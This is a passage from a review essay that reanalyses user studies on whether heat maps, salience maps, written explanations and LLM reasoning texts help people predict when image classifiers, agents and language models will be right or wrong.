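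Participants didn't know this mix of photographs. Always forecasting "detected" works well here only because the researchers included no photographs in which the classifier correctly reported no animal. Still, the classifier had reported an animal in nine of the 12 examples for every task, so participants could have guessed from the examples that "detected" was the more likely answer.

Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a horse, so predicting the classifier's output also means predicting whether it will be right. People expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. The published accuracies imply that they expected it to be right in 79% of the cases it got right and 58% of the cases it got wrong. Pooled across all 64 people, these rates give a $d'$ of about 0.6 and a $c$ of about −0.5, so people were only slightly able to tell successes from failures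 and were biased towards predicting success. Yang and colleagues' participants could tell them apart about as well without seeing any explanation.

Which forecasts did the maps improve? The paper gives two sets of figures for the classifier's errors. Over all participants, people correctly forecast 36.7% of the missed animals and 46.9% of the falsely reported ones. In the conclusion, a passage about performance with maps gives 43.8% and 49.2% instead. If those are the figures for the people who saw maps, and the groups were equal in size, the figures for the people without maps follow by subtraction:

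| Photographs | Number | All participants | Without maps (inferred) | With maps (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal correctly detected | 6 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Animal missed | 4 | 36.7% | 29.7% | 43.8% |
| Absent animal reported | 4 | 46.9% | 44.5% | 49.2% |
| All | 14 | 57.9% | 55.1% | 60.7% |

On this reading, people with maps made 25 more correct forecasts out of 448, and 18 of the 25 were about the four photographs where the classifier missed the animal. Discrimination ($d'$) rises from about 0.5 to 0.7, while response bias ($c$) moves only from −0.57 to −0.46, so the maps would have done more than make people doubt the classifier. But the margin of error for the rise in $d'$ is larger than the rise itself, even with every forecast treated as independent.

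This reading also depends on the wording of one passage, because the arithmetic works equally well if 43.8% and 49.2% belong to the people without maps. In that case, maps would have raised people's accuracy on the classifier's successes from 67% to 92% and lowered it on both kinds of error, which would mean that maps mainly made people more trusting. Alqaraawi and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual types of outcome, because they hadn't fully varied the order of the tasks and had left out correct "no animal" cases.

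*Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022) reports a pilot for the same line of research that found an even smaller effect. Twenty people could browse a large set of classified pictures before making ten forecasts about horses and monitors. Those with maps got 67% right and those without got 65%, which was not a significant difference. Participants browsed in very different ways, so they learned from different examples, and with ten people per group the pilot could have detected only a large effect. Some participants stopped relying on the maps when these highlighted things outside the object. They assumed the maps were faulty, but the classifier could have learned the wrong feature.

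### Naming a feature and knowing its weight

In the study with 64 people, maps had a much larger effect on what people wrote about the classifier than on their forecasts. Before each forecast, participants listed two or three features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. The researchers separated features a map can highlight, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle, from general attributes such as background, colour and blur. Features a map can highlight made up 83.9% of those named by people with maps and 54.6% of those named by people without. For horses, people with maps more often named the legs, outline, tail and belly.

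Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that the maps helped people learn about features the system is sensitive to. The maps clearly changed what people paid attention to, but the study doesn't establish that people were right about the features, because the researchers recorded whether a map could have highlighted a feature and not whether the classifier depended on it. They counted the answer "ears" the same way whether or not covering the ears would have changed the output.

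Even a correct list of features would not be enough to predict what a classifier will report. Suppose two classifiers each add the contributions of the legs and the tail, and report a horse when the total exceeds 0.5.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the legs | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Contribution of the tail | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Example photograph | 0.9, detected | 0.6, detected |
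| Heat map of the example, scaled to its hottest part | Legs twice as hot as the tail | Legs twice as hot as the tail |
| New photograph with the tail hidden | 0.6, detected | 0.4, missed |

The maps are identical, and a viewer of either one would correctly learn that the legs and tail both matter, the legs more so. But the new photograph gets opposite results, because the outcome depends on how far the score is above the threshold.

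The bar charts supplied the missing number by showing each example's score next to its threshold, so a viewer could have noticed that a score of 0.9 clears the threshold by more than 0.6 does. Yet people who saw both maps and charts gained no significant extra benefit, perhaps because combining the two over 12 examples is hard. With about 16 people in each of the four groups, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest adding a measure of how strongly a label depends on a feature across many pictures, such as how much the label "cat" depends on a nose.

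Maps of missed animals usually show very little heat, because the network found little evidence for the animal. A viewer can see that evidence was lacking but not which evidence. To learn why a horse went undetected, the viewer has to compare the picture with ones where the network detected a horse and work out which important part is hidden or looks unusual.

### When one visible rule is enough

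Maps can teach a lesson that transfers if the classifier follows a simple enough rule. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) trained crowd workers on a classifier's outputs and then tested them on new pictures without explanations. Each person did three rounds, each with five training pictures and seven test pictures. They saw the classifier's answers but never the correct labels. They could look back at the training examples during the tests, so they relied less on memory.

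The researchers compared people who were shown one of six kinds of map with people who were shown no map. Another group saw a map that marked whatever stands out to the eye in a picture and had nothing to do with the classifier. Each person saw only one kind of display, and each condition had about 30 people.

To score a kind of map, Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of people trained with it by the accuracy of people trained on the same pictures without it:

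$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new picture $x$. The person's prediction is $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ after training on $K$ pictures with explanations and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ after training on the same pictures without them. The overall utility score combines the values from the three tests and is close to their average. A score of 1 means the maps added nothing.

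The researchers used three pairs of classes. In the husky and wolf pictures, the classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The leaf pictures came from two plant families that untrained people can't tell apart by shape. The fox pictures showed kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 network often confuses. For the husky and wolf pictures and the fox pictures, the researchers chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. The accuracies below are averages over the three tests.

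| Pictures | No map | Unrelated map | Most useful map | Utility of that map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) | 1.13 |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (plain gradients) | 1.00 |

Three of the six methods were significantly better than no map for huskies and wolves, three were for leaves, and none were for the foxes. The unrelated map never helped noticeably, so the gains can't come merely from having something colourful to study.

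The gain of 21 points for huskies and wolves is the best evidence that a lesson from maps can transfer. The classifier relies mainly on one cue, so a person can state the rule in a sentence ("it predicts wolf when there is snow"). Snow is easy to recognise in a new picture, and people can apply the rule without knowing how much weight the classifier gives to ears or legs. Someone who can tell a husky from a wolf can also use the rule to predict errors, such as mistaking a husky in the snow for a wolf.

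The leaf result is less relevant to whether people can learn what a classifier is good at. Participants learned to predict which family the classifier would name, but people who can't identify the leaves don't know whether that name is correct. If the classifier was usually right, the maps may simply have taught them to identify leaves.

The utility scores may also understate how much the leaf maps helped. People without maps already scored 75.2%, so even perfect predictions would have produced a utility of only about 1.33, just below Grad-CAM's score for huskies and wolves. This makes scores from different tasks hard to compare.

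### Where to look and what to look for

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons why maps failed for the foxes. One was that the maps might not reflect what the network used. They measured this by deleting the most highlighted pixels and recording how far the classifier's score fell. By this measure, the fox maps were no worse than the others, and for the other two tasks the least useful methods were among the best. Another was that the maps were too complicated to read. The researchers roughly measured complexity by the size of a compressed image file. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but complexity didn't explain the failure with foxes.

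The third possibility was that a map shows which part of an image the classifier used but not which feature of that part mattered. If the map highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still has to work out whether the classifier responds to pointed ears, broad ears or the colour of the fur. The researchers cut out the highlighted regions for both classes and measured by computer how similar they looked. The more alike the regions were, the less useful the maps were, and the regions were very alike for the foxes. Snow and grass look very different, so for huskies and wolves the location of the highlighted region is almost enough to reveal the rule.

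This explanation also fits the dump truck case. But the strong correlation is not decisive, because it comes from six methods on only three tasks, and the tasks differ in other ways. Many of the husky classifier's errors have a single cause, while the network's mistakes about foxes may have many causes that people couldn't learn from 15 pictures. A better test would use classifiers with equally simple rules and vary only how alike the highlighted regions look.

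### Better descriptions without better choices

People may not find a rule even when it can be stated in one sentence. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, built two classifiers that were meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correct labels, and the other from pictures of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains, so the second mostly detected the wrong vehicles. Participants with some machine-learning experience studied 32 pictures with both classifiers' outputs. They then answered 12 questions about which classifier was more likely to be right about a given picture and three about which one to deploy.

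Some participants saw maps only during training, and others also saw them during the test. Besides Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, the researchers used an artificial "oracle" map, designed so that the difference between the two classifiers' maps always showed the right choice.

| Maps | Maps in training only | Maps in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
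| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without maps scored 67.8%, and no other group's score differed significantly from that after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest was the lower score of people who had SmoothGrad maps in both phases (p = 0.010, with a threshold of 0.0083).

This is weak evidence that maps don't help. The study had 43 participants in seven conditions, about six per condition, and its confidence intervals match a calculation that treats every answer as independent. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps only in training scored 12 points higher than those who saw no map, and a study this small could easily miss a real effect of that size. The oracle result is more informative, because anyone who understood those maps would have scored 100% when the maps were on the screen. Participants interpreted them in widely varying ways, which suggests that people needed instruction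 as well as a clearer map.

Only the oracle helped people describe the models more accurately, although Im and colleagues report this benefit for explanations in general. Of the people who saw the oracle, 41.7% mentioned that one classifier reacted to cars, compared with 16.7% of people without maps and 12.5% of people with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. With about six people per condition, these percentages correspond to five out of 12 people, one out of six and three out of 24.

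In another task, the same participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a classifier's output. The useful pattern was that if the classifier hadn't reported a bus or train in the clear picture, blurring didn't change that. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this, compared with only about three of the 24 with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, a gap unlikely to be chance even with such small groups. The maps seem to have drawn people's attention to details and away from a pattern visible in the outputs alone. However, people with maps did not make significantly worse predictions.

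### Predicting an agent's next move

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues compared descriptions and predictions in a larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and more fully in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They built a simple strategy game in which an AI agent controls a tank and chooses which of four objects to attack. The agent had learned by trial and error over 30,000 games. The 124 participants had no training in AI.

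At each of 14 decisions, participants saw the game map, predicted the agent's target and explained their prediction. Then they saw what the agent did. One group saw only the agent's action, and the other three also saw salience maps, reward bars or both. Because participants saw these only after predicting, each new decision tested what they had learned from the earlier ones.

The salience maps showed which facts about the objects most affected the agent's expected score. To draw them, the software changed one fact at a time, such as turning an enemy into a friend or altering an object's health by 30%, and measured how much the score changed. The reward bars, which are also static, divided the expected score into gains and losses, such as points for damaging an enemy fort.

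At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions for four main ideas. People who saw both salience maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, also scored significantly higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for salience maps was not quite significant (p = 0.086).

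No group's predictions showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions. Everyone faced the same decisions in the same order, so harder decisions near the end could have hidden some learning. But no group was consistently more accurate than the others either. The group with only salience maps was the most accurate at five decisions, when chance alone would give each of the four groups three or four. Although the group that saw everything wrote the best descriptions, it was the least accurate at three decisions, where the group without explanations was the most accurate.

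The sixth decision, one of those three, shows how someone can describe the agent well and still predict its action wrongly. A participant who had seen all the explanations reasoned that the agent considers its own health, then who is friend or enemy, and that it attacks enemies with more health. This matched part of the marking scheme, which gave credit for saying that the agent generally prefers large, healthy targets, but the prediction was wrong. A participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Something else outweighed the agent's general preference here, and a list of relevant factors doesn't show when that will happen.

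People with salience maps may also have made little use of them. Anderson and colleagues found that people with maps cited the current state of the game to justify their predictions about as often as people without explanations did. Those who saw reward bars were much more likely to imagine the agent's next explanation and predict from it, though this didn't clearly improve their accuracy. The comparison between the map group and the group without explanations needs checking, because their published counts are identical for ten decisions in a row, which could be a copying error. A participant who mentioned an object's size or health may also have been thinking of an earlier map without saying so.

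### Training people on an object detector

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, tested people before and after training, which shows more directly what they learned. The AI system, YOLOv5s, draws boxes around vehicles in street scenes. In both tests, 68 participants clicked on the vehicles they thought it would detect and on other things they thought it would mistake for vehicles. Between the tests, they studied 32 pictures showing what it had detected, missed and falsely reported. Half of the participants also saw salience maps during this training.

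After training, people identified a larger share of the system's false reports. But they also predicted more false reports overall, which would raise that share even if they were no better at predicting which objects the system would mistake for vehicles. They did not get significantly better at distinguishing the vehicles it would detect from those it would miss ($d'$). The maps made no significant difference to any of these results. With 34 people per group, the study could detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one.

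The participants also judged whether covering part of a detected vehicle would change the system's output. This comes closer to testing whether a feature matters than asking people to name features, because the researchers could check each answer against the system. People improved after training, but again about equally with and without maps. Qi and colleagues suggest that the maps added little because people were already looking at the right places. Deleting the parts of a picture that people had looked at lowered the detector's confidence about as much as deleting the parts that the maps highlighted.

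That may explain why maps helped somewhat with cats and horses but not here. Another likely reason is that the maps lack information about missed vehicles, which are the errors that matter most in a self-driving car. A salience map explains a box that the detector has drawn, and a missed vehicle usually has no box.

Before training, participants' predictions of the detector's performance across the pictures resembled their own performance at spotting vehicles. After training the resemblance was weaker, so they were less inclined to assume that the detector sees as they do. But their predictions were no closer to its actual performance, whether or not they had seen maps.

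## Explanations that make a system seem more competent than it is

An explanation can raise people's opinion of a system without teaching them anything about it. Suppose users rate a VQA system's ability to recognise colour at 2 out of 5, read a few fluent explanations and then rate it at 3. The new rating is more accurate if the system handles colour well, and less accurate if it can't detect colour at all. Either way, the users may be no better at spotting its wrong answers. To tell whether users have learned about the system or only come to think better of it, researchers have to know what the system can do.

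### A system that could not see colour

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave visual question answering (VQA) systems either a colour picture or a grayscale copy, which took away the systems' ability to recognise colours. Participants always saw the colour picture and didn't know that the systems sometimes received a grayscale copy. Because the systems were trained on colour pictures, the grayscale copies imitated a camera that breaks after training.

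Each system also wrote a short explanation of its answer. When asked what season a photograph showed, one system answered "summer" for the colour version, with the explanation that the grass was green and the trees cast shadows. It answered "fall" for the grayscale version, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry".

The researchers used 128 cases, half photographs and half computer-drawn scenes of coloured cubes, cylinders and spheres. They kept only questions that a system got right in colour and wrong in grayscale, so they could attribute every error to the missing colour. Two of the three systems build on a cut-down version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

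Of the 160 crowd workers, 80 saw only the answers and 80 also saw the explanations. Each worker judged 32 cases. They said whether the answer was correct, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the AI recognises colours, shapes and materials, understands the scene, and is competent overall.

Sieker and colleagues expected explanations to expose the defect. A wrong answer alone doesn't reveal which ability failed, so they predicted that people who saw only answers would give all the abilities similarly low ratings. An explanation that named the wrong colours, or avoided colour altogether, would point to the cause, so people who read explanations would lower their ratings for colour and keep their ratings for the other abilities fairly stable. They would rate overall competence higher than the answers-only group did, but colour no higher.

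The table gives simple averages of the published means for each combination of system and type of picture.

| Ability | Wrong answers (grayscale), no explanation | Wrong answers, with explanation | Right answers (colour), no explanation | Right answers, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| Materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
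| General scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

When the answers were wrong, explanations significantly raised every rating, including the one for colour. The tests treat each person's 16 ratings of grayscale cases as independent, but the p-value for colour (about $4 \times 10^{-15}$) is small enough to remain significant after a large correction.

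The hoped-for clues were missing because the systems could guess colours from the context or the question. Trees are usually green, and 59 of the 64 questions about the drawn scenes contained a colour term. Someone who reads that the trees are green next to a picture of green trees has good reason to think the system detected their colour.

### How much of the rise was an illusion

For right answers, explanations did not significantly change the ratings of the four abilities, and the average rating of overall competence fell. These results don't support the paper's claim that explanations make a system seem more competent "regardless of its actual performance". An appendix counts the difference in overall competence as further evidence that explanations make systems look better, although the rating fell. The fall came from the photographs, and mostly from one system, whose competence rating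 dropped from 4.50 to 3.71. That system writes its explanation in a separate step after the answer, and readers thought its explanations fitted the pictures less well than those of the other systems.

Explanations therefore raised low ratings and lowered some high ones. The gap in rated competence between right and wrong answers shrank from 2.77 points to 2.25. The scale may account for part of this, because ratings near 1 or 5 have little room to move except toward the middle.

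Some of the higher ratings may have been more accurate. Shapes remain visible in grayscale, so a rating of 2.18 for recognising them was probably too low. Only the higher rating for colour is clearly a mistake. Even so, people who read explanations ranked the abilities no worse, rating colour 0.37 points below the average of the other three, compared with 0.26 points for people who saw only answers. Sieker and colleagues call this weak evidence that explanations helped people find the defect.

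The explanations misled people about what the system could do in general, but people could still usually tell whether a given answer was right. Without explanations, they recognised 88% of the wrong answers as wrong and accepted 88% of the right ones. With explanations, the figures were 90% and 92%. People could judge the answers because they could see the picture, and they also noticed that the explanations of wrong answers didn't fit it.

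The design gave people little chance to learn about any one system. Each person saw a shuffled mix of systems, with and without colour, because the researchers didn't want them to get used to one setting. Nobody watched a single colour-blind system long enough to notice that it kept failing on colour. People based their ratings on one answer at a time, and might rate a system differently after using it for an hour.

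### Highlights in the wrong place

The study used only written explanations, which misled people in a way that requires words. If a colour-blind system relied on the trees in an image, a heat map would highlight them without describing them as green, so viewers would learn nothing about whether the system could distinguish colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants did expect too much of a system whose heat maps they had studied, but that study doesn't establish that the maps caused them to.

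*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite error in an experiment with highlighted pictures. Sixty students saw 40 pictures of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier. The labels were right 70% of the time for half of the students and 95% of the time for the other half. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw red boxes, either over distinguishing features such as eyes, ears and paws, or over the background and nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and first tested them on 14 people to check that viewers found them sensible or senseless as intended.

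The students then looked at 50 new pictures, without labels or boxes, predicted whether the classifier would get each one right, and finally estimated its accuracy as a percentage. At both levels of classifier accuracy, those who had seen senseless boxes predicted significantly fewer successes than those who had seen sensible boxes or none. They also estimated a significantly lower accuracy than the students who had seen no boxes. Sensible boxes didn't make people overestimate the classifier, although with 20 people for each kind of display the study could have missed a small effect.

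Nourani and colleagues call the low estimates an error because they fell below the accuracy that the students had observed. But the students were asked about new pictures, and a classifier that tells cats from dogs by the background, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow, may well do worse on pictures with other backgrounds. Lower expectations could have been a sound inference if the study had used a real classifier and faithful maps, but they were not sound here because no classifier had produced the boxes.

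The experiment shows that highlighting can change people's general estimate of a system, and the change carries over to pictures without highlighting. It can't show whether people learned which pictures the system would get wrong. The researchers counted how often people predicted success, but they couldn't check those predictions because the simulated classifier had no outputs for the new pictures.

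### First impressions

The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects what they believe about it later. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) analysed the results of 110 students who used a tool that searches cooking videos for activities, such as cutting a carrot. The students had to check whether kitchen staff in 30 videos followed a list of rules. Four rules involved things the tool detects well, and four involved things it detects badly. Everyone worked through the same rules, but about half of the students started with the tool's strengths and the others with its weaknesses.

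About half of each group also got explanations. These marked the parts of a video that determined the result, listed the three most likely activities in each part, and showed the tool's confidence in each object and action. The researchers expected the explanations to weaken or remove the effect of first impressions.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules, probably because they trusted its results too readily. Students who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but significantly underestimated how well it detected the things it was good at. Order did not significantly affect their estimates of how well it detected the things it was bad at. The researchers suspect this was because people mostly checked the videos the tool returned. They could catch false matches this way but would miss many of the videos the tool had wrongly left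 out.

Explanations had no significant effect on mistakes about the rules or on estimates of the tool's accuracy. The students also made 12 predictions about whether the tool would match a given video frame to a search. They got 59.9% right with explanations and 60.1% without. Judging from the published standard deviations, the study can rule out a benefit of more than about five percentage points.

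Yet students with explanations were significantly more confident in these predictions. This effect was clearest among students who had seen the system's weaknesses first. Without explanations, these students were unsure of their predictions, which was appropriate given their score of about 60%. Schuff and colleagues likewise found that explanations changed how predictable a classifier seemed to people but not how well they predicted it.

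Students who saw the system's weaknesses first also reported using the explanations less. A bad first impression may therefore keep people from looking at the information that could correct it. The explanations' one practical benefit was that students needed fewer searches per rule to reach about the same accuracy.

### Judging a language model by its explanation

Sieker and colleagues' participants could check an answer against the picture. People often can't check a language model's answer, so they may depend more on its explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people in this position. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right.

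Before answering, participants saw a response from a fictional model called "Theta". Its text came from ChatGPT and its links came from the search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The response gave the answer alone or added an explanation, links to sources, or both. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants who agreed with Theta were in effect judging its answer right. Discrimination ($d'$) and response bias ($c$) can therefore be estimated from the published averages.

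| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

People who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers chose questions for which Theta's wrong answers were often what people already believed. Explanations made people agree more in both cases. They clearly made people more willing to say "right", but the small rise in $d'$, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was well within its margin of error. Sources did help people tell the two apart, making them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

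Explanations of wrong answers were as convincing as explanations of right ones. On a seven-point scale, people rated how well the response justified its answer at 5.51 when the answer was wrong and 5.52 when it was right. But people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. One response, for example, claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, however, and the researchers hadn't added the contradictions deliberately, so these three questions may have differed in other ways.

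Explanations can have a similar effect when a system gives a score instead of an answer. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people assess six job applicants using suitability scores, three of which were 40% too low. People who saw explanations stayed closer to the bad scores than people who didn't, although the researchers had expected explanations to make those scores easier to notice. Explanations of accurate scores made little difference. The data date from 2022.

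### Arguments for and against an answer

Language models can also produce explanations that argue against their own answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared these with more usual kinds. Participants who had finished secondary school judged answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out long intermediate text before it answers, and half of them were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

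Five groups of 25 people saw R1's answer. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
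| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

People who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. Their $d'$ (again estimated from the group averages) was the highest of any group. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group. These results don't fit the paper's abstract, which concludes that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning texts led them to accept more answers whether right or wrong.

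All four kinds of explanation did better than none in this sample, but the study is too small to establish that any of them helped. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements. The largest difference in correct judgements is under seven points, with a margin of error of about ten points even if every judgement were independent. The arguments for and against remain promising because they seemed to help people without making them more inclined to accept answers in general.

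People accepted answers far more often when they found the full reasoning helpful, but finding it helpful was at best a weak sign that the answer was right. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published figures imply that the answers were right about 55% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. People rated helpfulness after they had judged the answer, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

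As in the barn-and-flagpole experiment, the comparison would turn out differently with a more accurate system. If the system were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, those who saw only an argument for the answer would judge 71% of the answers correctly, and those who saw both sides 66%. The one-sided explanation would score higher, even though people who saw it would accept 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 47% for people who saw both sides.

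## Static displays compared with examples and with explanations people can probe

A fixed heat map leaves out much of what a user would need to predict a system's failures, but only partly because it is fixed. The two imagined horse classifiers had identical maps, which couldn't show that only one of them would still report a horse if the tail were hidden. Another fixed display could show this, such as a copy of the photograph with the tail covered and the new score beneath it. A fixed display only prevents viewers from choosing which change to try.

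Other gaps come from the limits of what a heat map can depict. When the system missed an animal, the map was nearly blank, and Alqaraawi and colleagues judged such maps to be of negligible use. A fixed list of features, with the undetected ones in grey, would show what was missing. A heat map also can't indicate low contrast, even if viewers can redraw it, but a line of text such as "the picture is too dark" would.

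Researchers can test the effect of an explanation's content by comparing heat maps with other static displays, and the effect of its form by comparing a fixed display with an editable version of it.

### Similar pictures instead of heat maps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 crowd workers to accept or reject labels from ResNet-34, an image classifier. Half judged pictures from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 varied categories, and half judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images from the class the classifier named. One type of heat map marked the most noticeable object and did not depend on the classifier.

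| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation (another heat map) | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, similar images were significantly better than Grad-CAM and the unrelated map, but the paper doesn't report a significant advantage over confidence alone. On dog breeds, similar images and Extremal Perturbation were significantly worse than confidence alone.

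Nguyen and colleagues attribute the reversal to how similar the classes look. When the classifier called a bee eater a lorikeet, the similar images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked, so people could reject the label. But when it called an Eskimo dog a malamute, the three similar images showed malamutes that looked almost the same as the dog in the picture, which seemed to confirm the label. Heat maps often covered the dog's whole face, which also looked convincing. Most people also know far less about dog breeds than about everyday objects.

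The mix of pictures also matters, because someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any of the dog groups. The classifier was right on only a third of the pictures. It was wrong on another third, and the researchers had altered the rest almost invisibly to make it fail. An appendix to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* reports scores for the unaltered pictures separately for right and wrong labels, which allows an estimate of discrimination ($d'$) and response bias ($c$).

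| Pictures | Display | Accepted right labels | Accepted wrong labels | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 1.34 | −0.39 |
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 1.47 | −0.50 |
| ImageNet | Similar images | 89.3% | 36.7% | 1.58 | −0.45 |
| Dogs | Confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| Dogs | Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Dogs | Similar images | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

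With dogs, similar images mainly made people more willing to accept labels, which lowered their scores because most of the labels were wrong. The researchers reweighted the results for unaltered pictures to match the original dataset, where the classifier is usually right. People with similar images then had the highest score for dogs, 82.88%, just above the 81.14% from a rule that accepts any label with at least 0.5 confidence. People who saw confidence alone or a heat map did worse than the rule. So the reversal partly reflects how many errors the researchers put into the test.

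On ImageNet, similar images may have helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, but the rise of 0.24 in $d'$ over confidence alone has a margin of error of about 0.3. The comparison is also narrow because everyone saw a definition of the named class and three random pictures of it before each judgement, so even the group without similar images had seen examples.

This experiment measured decisions that people made jointly with the classifier, whose answer they could see. Someone who knows birds can reject "lorikeet" without knowing anything about the classifier, and participants didn't have to say which kinds of picture it gets wrong.

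Heat maps did better than examples in an experiment that hid the answer. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, asked 160 people which of two labels a classifier had chosen, one of which was correct. The researchers' regression coefficients imply the following approximate accuracies for a typical participant, with the two kinds of error in the experiment averaged together:

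| Display | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% |
| Heat maps | 95% | 46% |
| Example pictures | 88% | 34% |

Heat maps slightly raised $d'$, from about 1.3 to 1.5, while examples lowered it to about 0.8. This fits the case of the toaster and the quill, where the position of the heat revealed the hidden answer. That clue helps little once people can see the answer, and pictures of the named class may then be more useful. The experiment measured output prediction and, because one label was always correct, success prediction too. But people could see the display while they made their predictions, so the experiment doesn't establish what they had learned about the classifier in general.

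### Redrawing the map

In Alipour and colleagues' study of case-by-case prediction, one group could alter the VQA system's attention map. After predicting whether the system would be right and seeing its answer, they drew their own map. The system multiplied its grid of image features by this map, strengthening the features in the highlighted areas and weakening the others, and then answered again. People tried to correct the original answer if it was wrong and to change it if it was right. The researchers call this "active attention".

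People made their original prediction before seeing the answer, so it comes closer to testing knowledge of competence than a decision to accept or reject a visible label. On these predictions, the active-attention group was more confident than the other groups with explanations but less accurate on average. The paper nevertheless takes the higher confidence as a sign of a better mental model. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the active-attention group, because redrawing takes time and they completed little more than half as many trials as people who saw the same kind of map but couldn't alter it.

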